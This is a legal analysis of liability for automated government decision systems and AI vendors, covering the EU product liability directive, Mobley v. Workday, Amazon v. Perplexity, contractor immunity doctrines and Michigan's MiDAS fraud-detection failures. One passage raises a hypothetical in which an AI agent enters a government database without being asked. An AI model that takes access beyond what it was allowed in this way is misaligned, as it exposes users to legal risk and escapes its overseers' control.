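The European Union's product liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product and treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected by one day in May 2026. A system that an agency installed in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules.

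A claimant under the directive must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. National courts can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. They can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to meet. A company can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

Article 5, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, gives "any natural person" who suffers damage from a defective product a right to compensation. The victim need not have bought the software, which matters when the buyer is a government. But damage means death, injury (including psychological harm that a doctor can recognise), damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. Under the directive's preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability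 on their own, though these are the harms that government decision systems most often cause. If fraud-detection software wrongly flagged a Dutch family today, and the software were new enough to be covered, the family might claim for a parent's diagnosed depression but not for lost benefits alone. Claims based on a company's fault remain possible under national law.

The directive also covers organisations that develop software for their own use, but only if the first use is part of a commercial activity. Paying benefits is hardly that, so even the EU's new law probably leaves an agency that builds its own system less exposed to liability than a company that sells the same one.

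### Negligence, and the builder as its customer's agent

A negligence claim avoids the argument about products, but the builder can reply that it owed the claimant no duty of care because its contract was with the agency and it had no relationship with her. Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, such as lost benefits. The Michigan court that let the constitutional claims continue dismissed the negligence and product liability claims against two of the same companies.

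Discrimination law has produced the most successful claim so far against a seller of decision software, although the customers in the case are employers rather than welfare agencies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's applicant-screening platform. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

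US employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that an employer who delegates part of its hiring to Workday makes Workday its agent. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but accepted this theory for disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin wrote that, on Mobley's account, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but was recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She also saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a job to software from delegating it to a person.

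An agent normally works under its principal's control, but an employer can't see or direct the rules by which Workday's software ranks people. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, even one that the employer seldom uses. Employers can reconfigure Workday's features, audit the results, override individual decisions or cancel the contract. But a customer can cancel almost any software, so this test could wrongly make even a database company an agent in hiring. Chang therefore also distinguishes vendors whose scores carry weight in the decision from vendors that merely supply a tool. Crawford and Schultz make nearly the same distinction for state actors.

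The case has continued despite the change of government. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and in January 2025 the federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI hiring. Workday has used the Supreme Court's ruling to attack Mobley's age claim. Chang argues that neither development affects the theory that Workday is liable as an agent, because that theory relies on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". This seems right, but no appeals court has ruled on it in this case.

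In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, even for people outside California who applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

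The latest dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes on 10 November 2026, saying they would include millions of people. It also asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also said the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. Lin will hear Workday's arguments on 9 March 2027. If its description of the evidence is accurate, it will be hard for the plaintiffs to show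 that the software caused the rejections.

The ruling on group claims could decide whether the theory has any practical value. If the expert evidence cost $3 million, 15,000 people sharing the cost would pay $200 each. A single applicant would have to pay the full $3 million to prove that a program unfairly lowered her chance of one job.

Mobley's theory should apply when a city uses similar software to hire clerks, because the main federal law on employment discrimination also covers state and local governments. It would help much less when a government system denies someone a benefit. Title VI, the federal law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes, has no equivalent to the employment law's provision on agents. Individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, because the Supreme Court ruled out private suits over disparate impact in *Alexander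 v. Sandoval* (2001). In December 2025, as Chang notes, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI. So a claimant who discovered that a fraud detector flagged Black families twice as often as white ones would still have to prove that the discrimination was intentional.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness, so an honest design error is not enough for a conviction. An engineer whose code wrongly stops 5,000 people's benefits may have committed fraud if she found the error and then helped her employer assure the state that the system worked, so that the state would keep paying. If she wrote the code to cut off members of a particular ethnic group, she could face charges under the criminal counterpart of Section 1983. This criminal statute punishes people who wilfully deprive others of their federal rights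 under colour of law, and it can apply to private people who act jointly with officials.

A company can also be convicted of a federal crime that an employee committed in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, under a rule the Supreme Court approved in 1909. The rule is harder to apply to software because many people work on one system. One engineer may know that the data are unreliable and another that the program stops payments automatically, while neither knows that the two facts together will hurt people. In 1987, a federal appeals court in Boston accepted that a jury could add up what different employees knew and attribute the total to the company. Other courts have been sceptical, and adding up knowledge does not create an intention that no employee had. A convicted company pays fines and may lose government contracts.

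When an AI agent does something forbidden, a court may have to decide who did it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this question on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity sells a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for a user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI out of Amazon's store, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The case was civil, but the statute also carries criminal penalties for anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation.

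According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was a tool, not a person to whom the statute could apply. It therefore lifted an order that had kept the assistant off Amazon's site. The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and worried that a broader reading could make criminals of ordinary users.

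McCarthy (2026) had called the trial court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to AI agents, and welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. But the ruling is narrow. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and ZwillGen, a law firm, reports that the judges found almost no earlier cases on how to allocate responsibility for such agents. The court might have ruled differently if Perplexity's own servers had contacted Amazon directly.

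Applied to government, this reasoning shifts the risk of prosecution from the builder towards the official. Suppose a caseworker tells an AI agent to look up a claimant in a database that the caseworker has no right to enter. If the agent works through her browser, she is the one who accesses the database, and a prosecutor could charge her. If the agent enters the database without being asked, perhaps nobody has committed the offence, because the caseworker didn't intend the access, the agent is not a person, and the builder may not have intended it either. An engineer who secretly designed the agent to break in would be much more exposed to prosecution, because federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as though he had performed it.

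Builders are very rarely prosecuted, and no American prosecutor appears to have charged a company or an engineer over a government system's decisions. Engineers can go to prison for what their code does, as some did after Volkswagen's software cheated emissions tests, but that deception was deliberate. When a machine causes harm by accident, prosecutors may look first at the person closest to it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A county attorney found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide and eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

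The state also has a conflict of interest in prosecuting the builder of a government system, because it chose the software, paid for it, and may have spent years defending its results in court. A victim can file a civil suit without the state's permission, but she can't make a prosecutor bring charges.

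## How can a builder share the government's protection or pass on its risk?

A company that a victim can sue may still avoid paying. It can argue that it only did what the government told it to, and some private parties can claim the same immunity as an official. Contracts can also shift part of the cost to someone else. The court-made defenses mostly help suppliers to the federal government, and the Supreme Court twice refused to widen them in 2026.

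### Following the government's specifications

*Boyle v. United Technologies*, the 1988 case about the helicopter escape hatch, protects a supplier from claims over a design under three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government about any dangers it knew of and the government didn't. Without the duty to warn, a manufacturer that discovered a flaw would do better to keep quiet, since it might lose the contract by giving a warning.

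The Court took the idea from the law on suits against the United States. Nobody can sue the government for a policy choice, such as how much safety to give up for a helicopter's combat performance. If victims could sue the manufacturer over that choice, the government would still pay, through higher prices.

The government must have actually reviewed the design it approved. Five divers died in a diving chamber on a Navy submarine, and in 1989 a federal appeals court refused the defence to the chamber's designer because the Navy had merely rubber-stamped the company's drawings. An agency that signs off a vendor's 200-page software design without reading it may therefore give the vendor little protection.

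In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Thomas recalled two other limits from *Boyle*. A supplier generally has no defence if the government bought a stock model, or if the specifications didn't mention the feature that caused the harm. For example, if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still add whatever safety feature state law requires.

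The *Boyle* defense requires a federal interest strong enough to displace state law, and courts disagree about whether it covers civilian goods. The Third Circuit has applied it to an ambulance, while the Ninth Circuit confines it to military equipment. A company that sells benefits software to Michigan has to look for a similar rule in state law.

An older defence, from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), covers services. A contractor built dikes in the Missouri River on the government's orders, and the river then washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable. A contractor that carries out the government's instructions is liable only if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no power to grant that authority.

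A contractor can easily lose this protection. The Navy hired the Campbell-Ewald Company to run a recruiting campaign and approved its plan to send text messages, but only to people who had opted in. Jose Gomez, one of the 100,000 recipients, said he never had, and sued under a federal law against automated calls. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that working for the government doesn't give a contractor the government's own immunity, and that a contractor that violates its instructions has no protection. Fisher Phillips' *Bad News, Good News* (2016), a law firm's note on the case, points out a footnote that helps contractors, in which the Court rejected the view that *Yearsley* applies only to property damage from public works. A software company can presumably use *Yearsley* too, if it has evidence that the government directed and approved what it did.

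### Two rulings in 2026

Until this year it was unclear whether *Yearsley* gave contractors an immunity or only a defence. Alejandro Menocal, an immigration detainee, had sued GEO Group, which runs a detention centre in Aurora, Colorado. GEO made detainees clean the common areas for no pay and punished those who didn't with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. It paid $1 a day for other work, such as cooking and laundry. According to the opinion in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, reproduced by FindLaw, the trial judge found nothing in the government's contract requiring GEO to adopt these policies, so he rejected its *Yearsley* argument. GEO tried to appeal at once.

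All nine justices agreed in February 2026 that GEO could not appeal until the trial court had finished. Justice Kagan, writing for seven of them, explained that *Yearsley* is a defence rather than an immunity, because it protects a contractor only when it acted lawfully. An immunity protects people whether or not they broke the law.

The distinction affects who faces more pressure to settle. An official who loses a claim to qualified immunity can usually appeal before trial, and may never have to hand over her emails, while a builder that loses a *Yearsley* argument has to continue with the case. Appeals courts had split five to three on whether contractors could appeal early, according to the question the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to answer in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2025). Illinois Lawyer Now's *When Can a Defendant Immediately Appeal a Denied Defense in Federal Court* (2026)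 says the ruling matters mainly because of this "litigation leverage". A builder that must soon show its source code to the other side's expert has a good reason to settle, so the ruling slightly widened the accountability gap.

Justice Alito, who agreed only with the result, accepted that lawsuits against contractors raise some of the same concerns as lawsuits against officials, but he thought early appeals weren't necessary to keep contractors from becoming timid or distracted. His view is a judge's intuition, like Scalia's in *Boyle*, but it suggests that he worried less than Scalia about deterring contractors.

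*Hencely* came two months later. Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan who worked at Bagram Airfield. Nayeb, a Taliban operative, used tools he didn't need for his job to build a bomb on the base, and killed five people with it. The Army had cleared him for work despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban, but its investigation held Fluor primarily responsible because nobody had supervised him properly. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled when he confronted Nayeb, sued Fluor for negligence.

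A federal appeals court had blocked the suit, reasoning that state law does not apply to combat operations under military command. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct that the victim is suing over, and the Army had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Another law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), describes a change from a categorical rule to a "conduct-specific inquiry". So a company can't defend a faulty decision system merely by saying that it supplied the system for national security.

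Thomas added that Congress can protect contractors when it wants to, as it did for those that tested atomic weapons. (It has also done so for sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology, under the SAFETY Act.)

Alito argued in dissent that because Fluor intended to blame the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base, a jury might end up judging military decisions, with commanders as witnesses. A builder sued over its software would likewise blame the agency that chose the data and thresholds, and the trial would become an inquiry into the agency's choices. That may be a good thing for a benefits system, though not for military decisions.

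### Can a company claim an official's immunity?

A builder needs qualified immunity only if a court treats it as a state actor. Whether it can then claim the immunity depends on what kind of private party it is.

In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a Tennessee prisoner sued guards at a privately run prison over restraints he said were too tight. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the guards could not claim qualified immunity. Immunity is meant to keep officials from being too timid in their work, and the majority thought a private prison company had other ways to prevent this. The company can buy insurance and pay its guards more, and it may lose its contract to a competitor if they are too timid to do the job.

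*Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) had the opposite outcome. The city of Rialto, California, suspected that a firefighter on sick leave was doing building work at home and hired a private lawyer, Steve Filarsky, to help investigate. Filarsky ordered the firefighter to bring rolls of insulation out of his house for inspection. All nine justices held that Filarsky could claim qualified immunity. He was working alongside city employees who could claim it, and without it he might have faced the lawsuit alone. The Court distinguished *Richardson*, which involved a company running a whole institution for profit with little government supervision.

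A recent ruling from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, goes further than *Filarsky*. James DeLanis was a lawyer at Baker Donelson, a law firm that had the city of Nashville as a client. He also sat on Nashville's election commission, which approved a referendum on reversing a tax rise. According to DeLanis's own lawyers, Harris, Nolan and Gura, in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the city threatened to take its business elsewhere, and the firm fired him. In November 2025 the Sixth Circuit granted qualified immunity to the firm but denied it to the city councilman accused of making the threats, as Perez (2025) also reports in *Split 6th Circ. Shields Baker Donelson, Not City Councilman*.

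The trial judge had thought that only individuals, not companies, could have qualified immunity. The appeals court disagreed. It held that the firm could claim immunity because it was the city's outside counsel, though on unrelated matters. It then granted immunity because the firm had acted to protect its client base, not to punish DeLanis for his speech, and so had not violated a clearly established right. Judge Clay dissented, objecting that the majority had ignored the firm's commercial motive when deciding whether it could claim immunity, then relied on that motive to grant it. The objection is strong because the immunity is meant to protect people doing public work.

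DeLanis asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it conflicts with rulings in four other circuits. His petition was still pending on 6 August 2026, when Fellner, Bidwell and Jaicomo (2026) filed a brief for the Institute for Justice in *DeLanis v. Baker Donelson*. The ruling remains binding on trial courts in the Sixth Circuit unless the Supreme Court takes the case and reverses the ruling.

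A builder there would have a better claim than the law firm did, because it would at least be doing the work the government hired it to do. If the claim succeeded, the builder would also benefit from new technology as officials do, since no earlier case would have established that its conduct was unlawful. But *Richardson* still binds every federal court, and a large vendor that runs a state's benefits system for profit is much more like the prison company than like Steve Filarsky.

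### A finished model and a tailored one

Suppose a federal agency wants software to detect fraud in disability payments. It could buy a finished model from a company (the seller). The contract requires the model to process 100,000 files a day and catch 90% of known frauds, but lets the seller choose the method.

Or the agency could hire another company, the tuner, to adapt a model to 40 pages of instructions. One instruction is to flag anyone whose reported monthly income differs from tax records by more than $200. The tuner warns the agency in writing that the records show only annual totals, so people who work for part of the year will look dishonest. The agency tells it to go ahead. Whichever system the agency chooses, it wrongly flags a disabled woman who works only in summer.

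| Test | The seller's finished model | The tuner's tailored model |
|---|---|---|
| *Boyle*: approved, reasonably precise specifications | Fails, because the contract fixed the results and not the method | Passes, because the agency wrote the rule |
| *Boyle*: conforming product | No relevant specification to conform to | Passes if the software applies the $200 rule correctly |
| *Boyle*: warning of known dangers | A warning alone would not be enough | Passes, and has the letter to prove it |
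| *Yearsley*: valid instructions, followed | Fails, because nobody told it to flag her | Passes if the rule was lawful |
| Qualified immunity | Weak, because it resembles the prison company | Somewhat better, because agency staff supervised its work |

The seller is in the same position as the air-conditioner manufacturer because it could have fulfilled its contract without flagging her. The tuner could not have done so, because the agency ordered the rule that harmed her. But the tuner is still liable for its own mistakes, such as setting the threshold at $20 instead of $200.

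The tuner also loses *Yearsley* protection if the agency had no power to give the instruction. A rule that stopped payments without offering a hearing would probably violate the Constitution, and an agency can't authorise a constitutional violation. The same limit would matter if the government ordered a hidden loyalty. Working so closely with the agency also makes a court more likely to treat the tuner as a state actor. That matters less for a federal system, because victims can't bring constitutional damages claims against federal contractors.

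These doctrines fit written rules better than they fit machine learning. Suppose the agency told the tuner to train the model on 50,000 past decisions, and the model learned to flag people with foreign surnames. The tuner would say that the agency chose the data. The woman would say that no instruction mentioned surnames, so the tuner was free to correct the problem. Her argument seems better after *Hencely*, but a judge could reasonably rule for either side.

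The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a builder that never tests its model for bias has nothing to disclose. A court might still find the builder negligent for not testing, but *Boyle* itself gives builders little reason to look for problems, though it rewards them for reporting any they find.

### What a contract can and can't move

A liability cap limits what the builder owes its customer, often to one year's fees. A disclaimer removes promises that the law would otherwise read into the contract, such as a promise that the product is fit for its purpose. The woman never signed the contract, so neither clause generally limits her claim against the builder. The clauses matter when the state has to pay her and then tries to recover the money from the builder.

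A liability cap can be far smaller than the harm. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson 2023), a study for the privacy group EPIC, quotes an Iowa contract for Thomson Reuters's fraud detection software that limited fees for the initial work to $45,000. If that contract had also capped liability at that amount, 23 errors of $2,000 each would have exceeded the cap. Michigan paid Fast Enterprises $47 million to build and operate MiDAS, which falsely accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. A cap equal to that price would have left less than $1,175 for each of them.

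Indemnities can shift the cost of the woman's claim itself. Jones Walker describes customers indemnifying AI vendors in commercial contracts, but such promises are harder to get from governments. A federal agency generally can't promise to cover a vendor's losses without limit, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids agencies from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. Many states restrict such promises too, and standard state terms often require the vendor to indemnify the state instead, which adds to the builder's risk. The cancellation hypothesis is therefore less convincing for government contracts than for private ones.

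Bargaining power affects which terms an agency gets. Fergusson collected 621 AI contracts by sending records requests in 27 states and searching contract databases in all 50. Ten vendors accounted for more than $715 million of business across 42 states. This total is partly an upper estimate, because EPIC assumed that every state in a shared agreement without a fixed price had bought everything the agreement offered. During the pandemic, Deloitte made over $410 million from unemployment software in at least eight states without competitive bidding. Officials in at least 42 states had joined cooperative purchasing agreements, in which one state negotiates the main terms for all the others. An agency that buys this way may never negotiate over who pays for a wrongful accusation.

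Trade-secret clauses may protect builders more than liability caps do, because they affect people who never signed the contract. A woman who can't find out what rule flagged her will struggle to show that it was defective. When EPIC asked Illinois for records about a fraud detection system made by Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, the state withheld several documents as "proprietary and confidential". Fergusson also describes the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged a Wisconsin court's use of a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing him. The federal government urged the Supreme Court not to hear his case, partly because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", so the software's secrecy counted against him. But a clause can't stop a judge from ordering disclosure once the builder is a defendant, and since *GEO Group* a federal contractor can't delay disclosure with an early appeal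 under *Yearsley*.

Some contracts let the agency inspect the system, but that right may not cover whether the system's decisions are correct. Michigan could audit Fast Enterprises's data privacy and security at its own expense. This did nothing to catch the false accusations, because a system can keep people's data safe and still accuse them wrongly. When Michigan hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS, it required the company to deposit its source code with an escrow agent, an independent party that holds the code and can check it at the state's request. This is much more useful than a privacy and security audit, provided that the state requests the check.

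An agency that buys a service instead of software has even less access. The housing authority in Washington, DC, pays RentGrow for each search on a prospective tenant, including $18 for a criminal record check, but never receives the screening software. If the reports are biased, the authority has no easy way to investigate. This may also help RentGrow in court, since a company that sells reports can argue that it never supplied a product.

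### When the agency is the builder

Some agencies write their own systems. Oregon has run long-term care for older and disabled people on its own software since 1995. In 2020 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, identified 90 AI systems in state disability programmes. Fergusson notes that agencies had developed or managed many of them in-house.

If a state's own software had stopped the disabled woman's $500 a month, she would have no company to sue, because no one sold the state a product. The programmer who wrote the faulty rule is a public employee with the same qualified immunity as the caseworker, and the state has sovereign immunity in federal court. She could perhaps sue for negligence in state court, since many states allow some claims against themselves, but they commonly cap damages and exempt policy choices. A city would be more exposed to lawsuits, because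 it has no sovereign immunity and a rule in its own software looks like a city policy.

All 50 states buy AI systems from private companies, even though liability alone would favor building them in-house. Fergusson attributes this to agencies' difficulty hiring people with AI expertise. If that is right, the legal advantage of building in-house is too small to outweigh an ordinary staffing problem.

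Arizona combines the two. It developed its own system for benefit applications, Health-e-Arizona Plus, and pays Accenture to maintain it and support staff training. Fergusson recommends arrangements of this kind because officials who have and understand the software can audit and correct it. They are worse for someone the system has already harmed, because the state keeps its immunity and a contractor that maintains software to the state's design can more easily show that it was following instructions.

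## Who paid when automated decisions went wrong?

People whom Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused of unemployment fraud sued the officials who ran it, the companies that helped build it, and the state. The officials paid nothing, two companies paid $180,000 between them, and the state paid $20 million. Few other cases let us compare how officials and builders fared over the same decisions.

### How an unanswered form became fraud

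Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. FAST Enterprises supplied and configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. According to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators.

MiDAS searched for mismatches between benefit claims and other records, going back six years. One method spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the 13 weeks. A judge's opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* gives the example of a woman who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. A former employer's objection could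 also make someone a suspect, and the agency accepted these objections without question.

MiDAS then sent the suspect a questionnaire. The first question asked whether she had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "No". The second question, which did matter, asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers.

| Answer to the second question | What MiDAS did |
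|---|---|
| I needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Found fraud |
| I had not been paid yet when I reported; I gave net pay instead of gross; I did not understand how to report; I thought my employer reported for me | Found an honest mistake and demanded repayment |
| Other | Took the case out of the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Found fraud |

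An unemployed person might naturally say "I needed the money", and the form did not use the word "fraud" to warn her. The software ignored any written explanation she added unless she had ticked "Other". According to federal investigators, most of the fraud findings were against people who didn't reply at all. Many of them had moved house, or had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and had no reason to check their accounts with the agency.

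People found guilty of fraud had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest of 1% a month. Someone who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232. People had 30 days to appeal. The notices gave a telephone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency had failed to answer over 90% of the calls. If people did nothing, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

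The state profited from this. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state's penalty and interest fund had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million of it to help balance the budget. Some of those penalties were presumably deserved, but the agency had little financial reason to look for false accusations.

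The automatic findings stopped in August 2015. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, later testified that her staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. On 4 September an official at the US Department of Labor warned her by email that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". She replied a week later that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such rule, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. In November the department formally concluded that Michigan had broken federal law.

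### Where the 93% comes from

The best-known statistic about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from the agency's own review. In December 2016, FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency had re-examined 22,427 cases, overturned 93% of them, and was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people. The complaint in the federal lawsuit instead credited the figure to the state's Auditor General, and judges have repeated that attribution.

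The computer had decided all of those cases alone, so they weren't a random sample of the agency's fraud findings. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a second group of roughly 28,000 cases, which the computer had flagged but in which staff had played some part. The agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases in this group that it had reviewed by May 2017.

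In August 2017, Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reported the final count. The agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded $20.8 million. A month earlier, the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The 70% reversal rate is a better estimate than 93% for the agency's fraud findings as a whole, though it leaves out everyone who appealed. A reversal also doesn't prove the person owed nothing, since some people may have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

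The error rate was about half as high in the group of cases with human involvement, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the difference. Staff who started from a computer's accusation still got nearly half of their cases wrong, so they were not much of a safeguard.

### The officials win, eventually

In 2014 MiDAS found that Patti Jo Cahoo had obtained her unemployment benefits by fraud. She learned of this while preparing to file for bankruptcy, when she saw a $34,475 debt on her credit report. In March 2017 she and four others sued 19 agency employees and three contractors (FAST, CSG and SAS Institute), hoping to represent everyone MiDAS had falsely accused.

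The officials claimed qualified immunity, arguing that no earlier case had required officials to stop using a computer system because of reports that it performed badly. They also argued that MiDAS, not they, had caused the harm.

In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments and let the claim that the officials had denied people due process go ahead. Clay (2019), in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, wrote that accepting the first would hand officials "a roadmap for evasion", because they could avoid liability for familiar wrongs by committing them with new technology. The Supreme Court had long required a hearing before the government takes someone's property, and that gave the officials enough warning. He answered the second argument by writing that "MiDAS did not create itself", since the officials had put it into service, overseen it and enforced its findings. But the court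 had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, including that MiDAS cut off benefits immediately and that the officials knew most findings were wrong.

The trial judge, David Lawson, then narrowed the case. In December 2020 he refused to let it proceed as a class action, because whether the agency had treated a person unfairly depended partly on whether she had received its notices. In March 2021 he dismissed one plaintiff, who had suffered no constitutional injury, and three officials who had worked mainly on collecting debts. The two remaining officials were Moffett-Massey, whose name appeared on the questionnaires under the words "authorized by", and Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group. Geskey testified that he had advised against using decision trees to find fraud and that the agency's leadership had ignored him.

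In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to give both of them immunity. The evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs was receiving benefits when MiDAS accused her, so MiDAS hadn't cut anyone off. The agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices explaining how to appeal, and had taken their money only months or years later. The cases the court had relied on in 2019 concerned people who lost benefits or wages without any hearing. The majority said no earlier case had established that notices and appeals like Michigan's were inadequate when the loss came so much later.

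The dissenting judge thought this misunderstood the purpose of a notice. Cahoo learned of her debt from a credit report. Kristin Mendyk learned of hers when she next applied for benefits, after the agency had taken her tax refunds and part of her wages. Khadija Cole received a bill about 18 months after the finding, and Michelle Davison found out when the government intercepted her refund. The judge believed the harm occurred when MiDAS found each woman guilty and imposed the penalty, so an appeal afterwards came too late.

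The evidence about the notices was mixed. Lawson later pointed out that someone had logged into Cahoo's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings. The logins make her a less sympathetic example than someone whose letters came back undelivered, though they don't show that she understood a form that never mentioned fraud.

Both rulings treated the computer as legally irrelevant. In 2019 the use of software did not excuse the officials, and in 2023 the majority said it would have decided the same way if agency staff had done all the work. The majority agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", and that a computer should not decide whether someone intended to deceive. The officials won in 2023 because the right at issue was much narrower than in 2019. The majority declined to decide whether the questionnaires were unconstitutional,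 so another official who sends a similar form may be able to claim the same immunity.

No official paid damages, but Moffett-Massey lost her post as head of the agency. The state moved her to "special projects" in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017), after the press and a member of Congress criticized the system she had defended for years. She received immunity six years later.

### The vendors settle

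SAS was out of the case by 2021, but FAST and CSG were not. Both argued that they had only done what their contracts required, that they hadn't caused anyone's injuries, and that they weren't state actors. Lawson kept them in the case in March 2021 without discussing the state-actor argument. They asked him to reconsider, and he agreed that he had overlooked it. He rejected the argument in January 2022, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*. He considered both companies entwined with the agency because their employees worked beside state employees, used state email addresses and had a state manager as their "dotted line supervisor".

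It was less clear how much either company had shaped the accusations. A state manager testified that some FAST employees had helped draft the forms' wording, but two other state witnesses, including Moffett-Massey, said no contractor had. Lawson also accepted that the agency had decided to treat silence as fraud before it began working with FAST. The most harmful rule in MiDAS therefore seems to have come from the customer, like the $200 rule in the invented tuner example.

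After Moffett-Massey and Geskey won immunity, FAST and CSG were the only defendants left. At a trial, they would have had to answer alone for a system that officials had commissioned, approved and enforced, so they settled. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the plaintiffs had dropped the suit that week. According to Gilman, one company paid $120,000 and the other $60,000.

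If the four plaintiffs shared the $180,000 settlement equally, each got $45,000 before legal costs. That was a reasonable result for them, since the agency had demanded a total of $98,725 from the four, before interest. The settlement was tiny for the companies, at about 0.4% of the $47 million price of MiDAS. After almost seven years of litigation, they probably spent far more on lawyers than on the settlement, and a small company might have found those fees hard to survive.

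The court probably saved the vendors more money by refusing a class action than any contractor defence could have. Michigan itself later agreed to pay an average of $6,250 a person. At that rate, a settlement covering all 40,000 or so accused people would have cost $250 million, more than five times the price of the system. The victims in Cahoo's case could all complain about the same faulty design, but the court refused a class action because each still had to prove what notice she had received and how it had affected her.

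### The state pays

Grant Bauserman instead sued the agency itself in 2015, in Michigan's Court of Claims, which hears cases against the state. He relied on the state's constitution. The federal rules that stop a court from ordering a state to pay damages did not apply in that court, but Michigan law didn't clearly allow such a claim for money, and the case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice.

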